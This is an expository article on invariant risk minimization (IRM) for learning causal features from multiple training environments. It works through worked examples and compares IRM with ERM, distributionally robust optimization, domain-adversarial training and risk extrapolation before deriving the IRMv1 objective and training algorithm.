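# Invariant risk minimization: learning causal features from several training environments

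## Spurious correlations, training environments and causes

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources. It favours features whose relation to the predicted quantity is the same in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, hoping that such features would be the causes of the predicted quantity and that a model built on them would keep working in conditions missing from the training data. How well it works is disputed, and Lopez-Paz (2026), one of its four inventors, describes the empirical evidence for IRM over ordinary training as limited in *Against All Likelihood*. The method is also relevant to goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

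### Why ordinary training picks up unreliable cues

Supervised learning starts from examples that pair an input $X$ with a label $Y$: a photograph, say, and the word "cow". The aim is a predictor $f$ that gives the right label for new inputs. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, with higher numbers for worse ones, and the expected loss over a distribution of examples is the predictor's risk:

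$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y)$$

The distribution is unknown, so in practice one minimizes the average loss over a sample from it. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it is what people usually mean by training.

ERM makes sense if later examples come from the same distribution as the training sample. Given enough data, any cue that lowers the average loss in training will then lower it on later examples too, regardless of why the cue is predictive. So a learner that minimizes the average training loss will use any cue that helps, whether it is a cause or a coincidence.

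The standard example is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can therefore reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature, which means that its correlation with the label is real in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

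A network can reach zero training error and still rely on background colour. In Lopez-Paz's retelling, a few of the training pictures show cows on sand or camels on grass. The network learns the colour rule and memorizes these exceptions. In new pictures, it labels every cow on a beach as a camel. A network with more parameters than examples can fit the data in many ways. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that training tends to settle on the simplest of these, and that the spurious pattern is often simpler than the real one. A large patch of green, for example, is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

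### Environments and the worst case

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes within-distribution generalization, to new data from the process that produced the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, to data from a different process. The difference between the two processes is usually called distribution shift. Lyle gives the examples of tastes in films changing with age and a hospital replacing an imaging device. Cross-validation, the usual check on a trained model, tests it on held-out parts of the same data, so it cannot reveal weakness under a shift that the developer did not foresee and include in the evaluation set.

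Learning about such shifts requires data that already contain some, so IRM assumes that the training data come divided into separate environments. An environment, written $e$, is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, and a predictor $f$ has a separate risk $R^e(f)$ in each one. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries, where each country is an environment, and economic data divided into consecutive blocks of time. The observed environments are a small part of those of interest, which in these examples include all the other countries and all future periods.

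In the cow and camel example, suppose the environments are two countries, each with as many camel pictures as cow pictures. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures in one country and 90% in the other, and the camel pictures mirror this pattern, with sand in place of pasture. The rule "green means cow" is then right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. The rule looks useful in both countries, but the difference in its accuracy is evidence that the link between grass and cows depends on where the pictures were taken. The link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" is the same in both countries.

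Pooling the two sets in equal parts and shuffling them produces a collection in which the colour rule is right 85% of the time, as it will be in any test set drawn from that collection. The cue now looks stable, and no analysis of the shuffled pictures can reveal that its reliability differed between the original sets. Such shuffling is routine. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This makes the training and test data more alike, as the usual theory requires, but it discards information about what was constant from writer to writer.

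Keeping the environments apart also allows a stricter aim than a low average. Let $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ be the training environments and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ the much larger set of all environments, seen and unseen. The OOD objective is to find the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

Using a maximum instead of an average doesn't require guessing how often each environment will occur. It also means that a single environment in which grass appears with camels is enough to ruin the colour rule's score. The larger set of environments includes hypothetical conditions as well as real ones, and the 2019 paper mentions switching off the Sun. Nobody can compute this maximum from data, because most of the environments are unobserved. Connecting the unobserved environments to the observed ones requires an assumption, and IRM uses a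 causal one.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving its variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. The arrows in the equations are assignments and do not run backwards. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, in which the task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

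The three $N$ terms are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which can differ between environments, and $N_2$ has variance 1. In these equations, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged, for example by fixing $X_2$ at zero or changing the spread of $X_1$. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution, and hence a new environment.

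Separate least-squares regressions for $Y$ in two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other with $\sigma^2 = 20$, give the following coefficients.

| Inputs used | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, $X_1$, gives the same coefficient in both environments. ERM nevertheless also uses the effect, $X_2$, because doing so greatly reduces the average loss. On the pooled data, the best rule is roughly $0.06X_1 + 0.94X_2$, with a mean squared error of about 0.94, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a mean squared error of 15.

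If an intervention then fixes $X_2$ at one million, the pooled rule predicts a value near 940,000 for $Y$, which is rarely more than about ten from zero, and its squared error is close to $10^{12}$. The error of the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ doesn't change. Since $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains interventions that make $X_2$ arbitrarily large, any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case risk infinite. Interventions on $X_1$ likewise force its coefficient to be exactly 1, so the causal rule is the only linear one with a finite $R^{\mathrm{OOD}}$.

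The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes depends only on the function in $Y$'s own equation and the noise in that equation. An intervention on another variable may change which values the causes take, but it changes neither the function nor the noise, so the distribution of $Y$ given those values stays the same. The relation between $Y$ and its effect $X_2$ can change, because it depends on the equation for $X_2$ and on how widely $Y$ varies, which in turn depends on $X_1$. A change in any of these changes the best guess of $Y$ from $X_2$. Bühlmann states the result for direct causes as a proposition and calls its proof trivial.

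It requires that nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. If the equation for $Y$ could change arbitrarily, past data would be no guide to it. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this condition slightly by letting the noise in $Y$ vary within a finite range, as it does in the example, as long as the expected value of $Y$ given its causes stays the same.

### From econometrics to invariant causal prediction

Economists linked causes to invariance long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. A discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* credits the original concept to Ragnar Frisch, who called an economic feature autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. Bühlmann credits a 1943 paper by Trygve Haavelmo with the observation that causal variables lead to invariance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*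 trace Judea Pearl's work on causal models to the same tradition, in which an equation describes the outcome of a hypothetical experiment.

The philosopher James Woodward argued that a generalization describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) stresses that a relation can hold under some changes and not others, so a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it specifies which changes it covers. In economics, Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that people adapt their behaviour to a new policy, so a regularity that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

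The arguments so far infer invariance from causes. Bühlmann finds no serious attempt to infer causes from observed invariance before *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016). Its procedure, invariant causal prediction, takes a list of named variables and a target $Y$, with data from several environments. For every subset of the variables, the researcher tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in all environments. The procedure rejects the subsets that fail and returns the variables common to all the remaining subsets.

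The three-variable example shows why we take the intersection of the subsets that pass. Suppose the environments differ only in the spread of $X_1$, and the noise in $Y$ stays fixed. The empty subset fails because $Y$ varies more in one environment than in the other, and $X_2$ alone also fails. $X_1$ alone passes, and so does the pair $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the equation for $X_2$ is the same in both environments. The intersection of the two passing subsets is $X_1$, the true cause.

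If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the intersection contains only direct causes of $Y$. It can include a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes, since otherwise that set is among the accepted subsets and the intersection lies inside it. The researcher need not know which variables the interventions targeted, provided none acted directly on $Y$ and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

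The drawback is that the procedure is cautious. With a single environment, every subset passes the test trivially, including the empty one, so the procedure returns nothing. More environments can add to the causes that are identifiable in principle, but never remove any. The procedure also returns nothing on the original version of the example, because the noise in $Y$ differs between environments. Even the true cause then fails a test that requires the errors to have identical distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as one motive for a different approach.

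Their larger objections concern images. One is the amount of computation required, since $p$ variables have $2^p$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the preprint of the same paper, suggest capping the number of causes or discarding unpromising variables beforehand with an ordinary regression. These steps make a problem with many genes manageable, but they do little for a photograph, where the variables themselves are the problem. A given pixel may fall on a horn in one picture and on sky in the next, so it makes little sense to ask whether that pixel causes the label "cow". Causation holds between the things in front of the camera, and no subset of pixels consistently corresponds to those things.

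The 2019 paper also objects that invariant causal prediction applies only to linear models. This was already out of date, since Bühlmann's 2018 lecture lists a nonlinear version with published software. The paper's point about pixels does not depend on this objection.

Arjovsky and colleagues set out to add a way to learn the variables as well as choose among them. Instead of searching through subsets of given inputs, they train a representation, a function $\Phi$ that turns the raw input into features, and require that a single classifier on top of those features be the best possible in every training environment. They also wanted a requirement that gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, could work on directly, without a list of hypothesis tests or a causal graph drawn up in advance.

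## What makes a predictor invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues turn the requirement of a single best classifier into a formal definition, their Definition 3. For a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that works on its features, the combined predictor, written $w \circ \Phi$, applies $\Phi$ first and then $w$. The representation elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if

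$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

In words, no other classifier on the same features has a lower risk than $w$ in any of the environments.

An optimal classifier only has to be the best among those that receive the same features. In the cow and camel example, a classifier that uses the animal's shape is optimal in this sense if no other classifier achieves lower risk from the shape alone. It remains optimal even if also using the background would lower the risk in both countries.

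Whether a representation passes the test also depends on the loss. Suppose $\Phi$ records only whether the background is green. If the loss counts mistakes, "green means cow" is the best rule in both countries, so the background passes. If the loss scores probabilities, the background fails, because the best estimate of the chance of a cow given a green background is 80% in one country and 90% in the other, and no single estimate is best in both.

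### The expected label given the features

Two common losses that score predictions in this way are the squared error and the cross-entropy. For both, the best classifier has a simple form. Take the squared error and fix a feature value $h$. The expected loss in environment $e$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(h) - Y^e)^2 \mid \Phi(X^e) = h\big] = \big(w(h) - \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h\big)$$

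The classifier does not affect the second term, and the first is zero when $w(h)$ equals the expected label given the features. For a label that is either 0 or 1, the average cross-entropy of a predicted probability $q$ is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, where $p$ is the true probability that the label is 1. This is lowest at $q = p$, which is again the expected label.

The best classifier in each environment is therefore the conditional expectation in that environment. One classifier can be the best in all of them only if these expectations agree:

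$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both.

The definition constrains only feature values that the environments share, so any representation that reveals which environment an example came from satisfies it trivially, unless something limits the classifiers used with it. Suppose every picture from the first country carries a small watermark, and $\Phi$ records both the watermark and the background colour. The classifier can then predict "80% cow" for green with a watermark and "90% cow" for green without one. It is optimal in both countries, although it relies on the background.

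Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, describe equal conditional expectations as the minimal requirement among methods of this family. According to *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025), invariant causal prediction requires the whole conditional distribution to match. The two requirements are equivalent for a binary label, because a single probability determines its distribution. They differ in the three-variable example from the previous section, where the cause $X_1$ satisfies Definition 3 but fails the stricter test because the noise in $Y$ varies between environments.

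Recent papers still disagree about what must stay the same across environments. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) assumes that both the equation for $Y$ and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment, while *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) holds only the regression function fixed and lets the noise distribution vary.

### Calibration in every environment

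A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the patients it gives a 90% chance of illness, for example, 90% are ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) show in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that invariance amounts to calibration in each environment separately. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients in two hospitals a 90% chance of illness. If the true rate is 85% in one hospital and 95% in the other, the features behind the prediction are related to illness differently in the two hospitals, and the classifier may be relying on a spurious correlation.

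An invariant predictor is calibrated in every environment. Its $w(h)$ is the expected label for every feature value $h$ in every environment, so averaging over all the feature values that lead to the same prediction gives an expected label equal to that prediction. Conversely, a predictor $f$ that is calibrated in every environment is invariant, because it satisfies the definition with $\Phi = f$ as the representation and $w$ as the identity.

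Wald and colleagues also treat a classifier whose outputs are wrong in the same way everywhere, such as one that predicts 90% where the true rate is 70% in both hospitals. They prove that one remapping of its outputs can make it calibrated in every training environment without increasing its mean squared error in any of them.

Calibration on pooled data is a much weaker property. In the cow and camel example, a classifier trained on the shuffled pictures assigns an 85% probability of "cow" to pictures with a green background. That probability is correct for the shuffled collection as a whole but wrong in each country. Developers can therefore check an existing model by measuring its calibration in each environment, as long as they have kept the data from each environment separate.

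For regression, Wald and colleagues require a predictor to estimate both the mean and the variance of $Y$ correctly. This requirement goes beyond Definition 3. In the three-variable example, no predictor based on $X_1$ alone can give the correct variance in both environments, because the variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

### What invariance costs in the three-variable example

Write $s$ for the shared variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$, so that $s$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The equations are $Y = X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = Y + N_2$, where $N_2$ has variance 1. A linear rule $\hat{Y} = aX_1 + bX_2$ then has the error

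$$\hat{Y} - Y = (a+b-1)X_1 - (1-b)N_Y + bN_2$$

The three terms are independent with mean zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$R_s(a,b) = s\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2$$

All the coefficients in the earlier table come from minimizing this expression. With $X_1$ alone, $b = 0$ and the minimum is at $a = 1$, whatever the value of $s$. With $X_2$ alone, $a = 0$ and the best weight is $2s/(2s+1)$. With both inputs, the best weights are

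$$a = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad b = \frac{s}{s+1}$$

The weights on both inputs change with $s$ even though the equation for $X_2$ is the same in the two environments. Each input is an estimate of $Y$, with error variance $s$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, and the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. When $Y$ becomes noisier, $X_1$ becomes a worse estimate, so the best rule puts more weight on $X_2$.

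Pooling equal parts of both environments gives the same expression with $s = 15$, so the exact weights of the ERM rule are $1/16$ and $15/16$. Its risk is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. The causal rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a risk of 10 in the first and 20 in the second, about 11 and 21 times the risk of the ERM rule. The gap would be the same on held-out data from these two environments, so a developer who chooses models by their accuracy on such data will reject the invariant rule.

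The intervention that fixes $X_2$ at one million reverses the comparison, but much smaller changes do too. If the variance of $N_2$ rises from 1 to above 11.3, the causal rule is better at $s = 10$. Even with no change to the equation for $X_2$, the causal rule is better in any environment where $s$ falls below 0.88, because $X_1$ is then the more precise estimate. Whether invariance is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how likely such changes are.

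Calibration makes it possible to find every invariant linear rule in this example. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, a rule is calibrated exactly when its error is uncorrelated with its prediction. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) describes related methods for linear regression that penalize correlations between the errors and the inputs. Here the condition is

$$s\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] - b^2 = 0$$

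For this to hold at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the bracket and $b^2$ must each be zero. Then $b = 0$ and $a(1-a) = 0$, which leaves only the rules $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = 0$. Two environments are therefore enough to exclude every linear rule that uses the effect.

However, the evidence against the pooled rule is weak. Its predictions are about 1.5% too large in the first environment and 0.8% too small in the second. In the first environment, the discrepancy reaches two standard errors only at around 800 examples. After the intervention, the same rule is off by a factor of nearly a hundred billion, so a rule that is almost invariant in training can still fail very badly later.

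### Worst-case training risk

Several other methods use separate environments to improve performance in new conditions, and their aims are easy to confuse with invariance. The table below gives the linear rule that each criterion selects in the example. The last column shows the risk at $s = 10$ after an intervention fixes $X_2$ at one million.

| Criterion | Rule selected | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 20 | Risk after intervention |
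|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk (ERM) | $0.06X_1 + 0.94X_2$ | 0.92 | 0.96 | $8.8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Lowest worst-case training risk | $0.05X_1 + 0.95X_2$ | 0.93 | 0.95 | $9.1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Equal feature distributions | $0$ | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Equal risks | $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | $10^{12}$ |
| Invariance, then lowest risk | $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the largest risk among the training environments. Its more general form first subtracts a baseline $r_e$ from each risk, so that an environment with a lot of unavoidable noise does not dominate:

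$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big)$$

Without baselines, the noisier environment has the larger risk for nearly every rule in the example, so DRO fits only that environment. It puts slightly more weight on the effect, $X_2$, than ERM does. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2015 to use the variance of $Y$ as the baseline. In the example, DRO with this baseline fits only the other environment, and the weight on $X_2$ drops only to 0.909.

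Arjovsky and colleagues prove that changing the baselines $r_e$ cannot solve the problem. Minimizing the largest adjusted risk is the same as finding the smallest number $M$ for which $R^e(f) - r_e \le M$ in every training environment. Under standard regularity conditions for constrained optimization, the solution is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the risks, $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$ with $\lambda_e \ge 0$. In the example, any weighted average of the two risks is the earlier formula with $s$ between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ always lies between 0.909 and 0.952.

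"Invariant Risk Minimization" concludes that robust learning works for noise levels between those seen in training, while invariance extends to all noise levels. The risks in the example support only part of this claim. If the equation for $X_2$ stays the same, the DRO rule has a lower risk than the causal rule at every $s$ above about 0.9. At $s = 1{,}000$, its risk is 3.2, compared with 1,000 for the causal rule. The causal rule does better when $s$ is small or when the equation for $X_2$ changes.

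### Equal feature distributions

Domain-adversarial training looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment. A second network is trained to predict from the features which environment an example came from, and training adjusts the representation until it cannot. Many researchers call the result an invariant representation, which can be confusing because Tang and Liu use that term for a representation that satisfies Definition 3.

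In the example, this criterion rules out the cause, because the variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rules out every other nonzero linear feature, because the variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is $s[(a+b)^2 + b^2] + b^2$, which is the same in both environments only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Causes vary between environments in most real problems too. For example, the proportion of smokers can differ between two hospitals even though smoking affects the lungs in the same way at both.

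The criterion also fails when label frequencies change between environments. Suppose 50% of the labels are 1 in the first environment and 90% in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier must predict 1 equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment therefore predicts 1 half the time in the second. Its accuracy there is at most 60%, because it can be right on all of its predictions of 1 and on the 10% of examples labelled 0. Arjovsky and colleagues give the maximum as 20%, which appears to be a mistake. Their objection still holds, because ordinary training on the first environment could have produced a classifier that works in both.

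Conditional versions of the method match the distribution of the features given the label. If the labels are equally frequent in all environments, this condition is stronger than Definition 3, by Bayes' rule. In the three-variable example, however, the distribution of $Y$ changes between environments, and conditional matching wrongly selects the effect $X_2$ instead of the cause $X_1$. Given $Y$, $X_2$ has mean $Y$ and variance 1 in both environments, while the variance of $X_1$ is 5 in one and 10 in the other.

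### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation (REx), introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), rewards predictors whose risks are similar in all training environments. Its simpler version adds the variance of the risks to the training objective, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows the risks have to become equal. The idea suits the cow and camel example because a rule based on the background is wrong on 20% of pictures in one country and 10% in the other, whereas a rule based on shape should be about equally accurate in both.

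In the three-variable example, equal risks lead to the opposite result. The difference between the risks in the two environments is

$$R_{20}(a,b) - R_{10}(a,b) = 10\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (1-b)^2\big]$$

A linear rule has equal risks in the two environments only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. This rule, $\hat{Y} = X_2$, uses only the effect. Its error is $N_2$, whose variance is 1 in every environment, while the causal rule's error is $N_Y$, whose variance doubles from one environment to the other. Definition 3 excludes $\hat{Y} = X_2$ because the best multiple of $X_2$ has coefficient 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, rather than 1 in both.

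An appendix to the REx paper reports the same problem. Requiring equal risks recovers the causal rule if only the noise in the effect differs between environments, but recovers the rule based on the effect if only the noise in $Y$ differs. The paper's simulations are consistent with this. In one set-up where the noise in $Y$ varied, the average squared error of the estimated weights on the effects was about 19 for REx and 0.1 for IRM.

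The paper also reports an unsuccessful attempt to correct for differing noise by subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each risk. The three-variable example suggests why this fails. The variance of $Y$ is $2s$, and once it is subtracted, the rules with equal adjusted risks across environments include $\hat{Y} = 0$ and $\hat{Y} = 2X_1$, which have the lowest total risk among them. Subtracting only the noise in $Y$, which is $s$, would single out $\hat{Y} = X_1$, but knowing that noise level requires already knowing how well the causes predict $Y$.

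REx assumes that the whole mechanism for $Y$ is fixed, including the noise, while IRM needs only the expected value of $Y$ given its causes to stay the same. Under this stricter assumption, the REx paper proves that exactly equal risks recover the causal coefficients in a linear model if the data include three different interventions on every input. A later method, NegDRO (2024), also uses the invariance of prediction risks to identify causal coefficients, according to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026).

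Encouraging equal risks, as REx does, has an advantage under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and label does not. The full input, $\Phi(x) = x$, is then already an invariant representation, so Definition 3 excludes nothing and gives no basis for IRM to differ from ERM. REx still gives more weight to environments with a high risk, which can help a model of limited capacity. However, REx does not distinguish between high risk caused by a poor fit and high risk caused by noisy labels. If the labels are noisy, it can make predictions in the other environments worse for no benefit.

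### The empty set of features

The second invariant rule in the example, $\hat{Y} = 0$, uses no features. If a representation maps every input to the same value, the classifier can do no better than predict the average label. If that average is the same in every environment, the constant prediction is optimal in all of them and satisfies Definition 3. Tang and Liu note that such a representation scores perfectly on their measure of invariance but has little practical use. Wald and colleagues similarly note that a classifier that always predicts the average label is perfectly calibrated on a single environment.

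Restricting the classifiers can leave a constant as the only invariant rule. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The best rule of the form $\hat{Y} = aX$ has $a = 0$ in every environment, because positive and negative values cancel out. The only invariant rule of this form is therefore $\hat{Y} = 0$, although $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$. A classifier that could square its input would recover the invariant relation.

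An invariant predictor must therefore also be accurate to be useful. The REx paper cites a 2020 result by Koyama and Yamaguchi about representations for which the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features is the same in every environment of interest. Under fairly general assumptions, the representation of this kind that carries the most information about $Y$ also solves the worst-case problem. IRM instead selects the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk in training. In the three-variable example, that total is 60 for $\hat{Y} = 0$ and 30 for $\hat{Y} = X_1$, so IRM selects $X_1$, the cause.

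## The training objective and its practical version, IRMv1

The full IRM problem looks for the lowest total risk among invariant predictors:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ and $w$ must satisfy a constraint for every classifier $v$ and every training environment $e$:

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi)$$

The constraint is the definition of invariance from the previous section, applied to the training environments. It requires $w$ to minimize the risk in each of them, given the features from $\Phi$.

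The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ would require finding the best classifiers for it in every environment and then seeing whether the environments have one in common. Any change to $\Phi$ changes all of these inner problems. Training a neural network involves thousands of small changes, so solving the problem as stated would require thousands of complete rounds of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, that needs only ordinary gradient descent.

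### From a constraint to a penalty

Their derivation begins by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM. Gradient descent requires the penalty to change smoothly with $\Phi$ and $w$.

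For a linear classifier and the squared error, the best classifier in each environment has an explicit formula, the least-squares solution:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$, but it can grow without bound as the representation approaches the right one. In the three-variable example, suppose the representation outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ scales the effect, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$ uses only $X_1$. At $c = 0$ the representation is the right one and the penalty is zero. For any other $c$, the penalty in the environment with $s = 10$ is $0.83\,(1 + 1/c^2)$, which is 1.7 at $c = 1$, 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,300 at $c = 0.01$.

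The penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, the correct value, but is zero at $c = 0$ itself. As the feature $cX_2$ shrinks, its least-squares coefficient grows to compensate, and the distance grows with the coefficient. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore increase $c$, adding more of the effect $X_2$ to the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues also say that the penalty approaches zero for very large $c$, although with these features it levels off at 0.83.

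The remedy is to avoid the matrix inverse. The least-squares solution satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and the size of the mismatch between the two sides can serve as the penalty:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\,w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big] \Big\|^2$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. In the example it equals $c^2 s^2$, which is $100c^2$ at $s = 10$ and falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does. The large coefficient on a tiny feature no longer matters, because the formula multiplies it by the feature's tiny variance.

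### Fixing the classifier at 1

Training could shrink the new penalty by rescaling the features, without making the model any more invariant. Dividing all the features by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier's weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty a million times smaller.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by holding $w$ constant and training only $\Phi$. In principle this loses nothing, since the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. They could even choose $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which uses only the first feature. The representation might then as well output a single number, so that $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and the scalar 1.0 is a "dummy" classifier on top.

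It seems odd to test invariance with a classifier that does nothing. The justification is the paper's Theorem 4, which concerns linear rules. Let $v$ be the vector of weights that a rule puts on the inputs, and let the risks be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ can be split into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e$$

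The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions are multiplied by a common factor slightly different from 1. The condition therefore means that scaling all the predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any environment, and a scalar classifier is enough to test this.

Let $v = \Phi^\top w$, where $\Phi$ is a matrix. If $w$ is optimal in environment $e$, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which is $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$, must be zero. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Conversely, if $v$ is perpendicular to the gradient in every environment, then some matrix $\Phi$ discards all the gradient directions but keeps $v$. The gradient with respect to the classifier is then zero in every environment, so the classifier is optimal in each one if the risk is convex.

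At the causal rule in the three-variable example, $v = (1, 0)$ and the gradient of the risk is $(0, -2s)$. Giving $X_2$ a small positive weight would lower the risk in both environments, but rescaling $X_1$ would not. Because both gradients lie along the $X_2$ axis, a representation that discards $X_2$ makes the rule invariant.

The last step extends the penalty beyond least squares. For the squared error, the mismatch in the normal equations is half the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. One can take this derivative for any differentiable loss, and its square gives the practical objective:

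$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big] \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

With squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\,\Phi(X^e)]$, so the penalty is zero when the product of the error and the prediction averages zero. With cross-entropy, $w$ multiplies the log-odds, and the derivative shows whether the predictions are too confident or too cautious overall. If the network has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them.

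### The algorithm

In practice, training with IRMv1 goes as follows.

1. Keep the training data separated by environment. Set up a network $\Phi$ with one output, or one per class, and set the dummy classifier $w$ to 1.0 for good.
2. Draw a batch of examples from each environment and compute the loss of the prediction $w \cdot \Phi(x)$ on each one.
3. Average the losses within each environment to estimate its risk.
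4. Split each environment's batch at random into two halves. Differentiate the average loss of each half with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$, and multiply the two derivatives to estimate the penalty.
5. Add up the risks over all environments, then add $\lambda$ times the sum of the penalties.
6. Adjust the parameters of $\Phi$ by one step of gradient descent on this total.
7. Return to step 2, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to a large value after an initial period.

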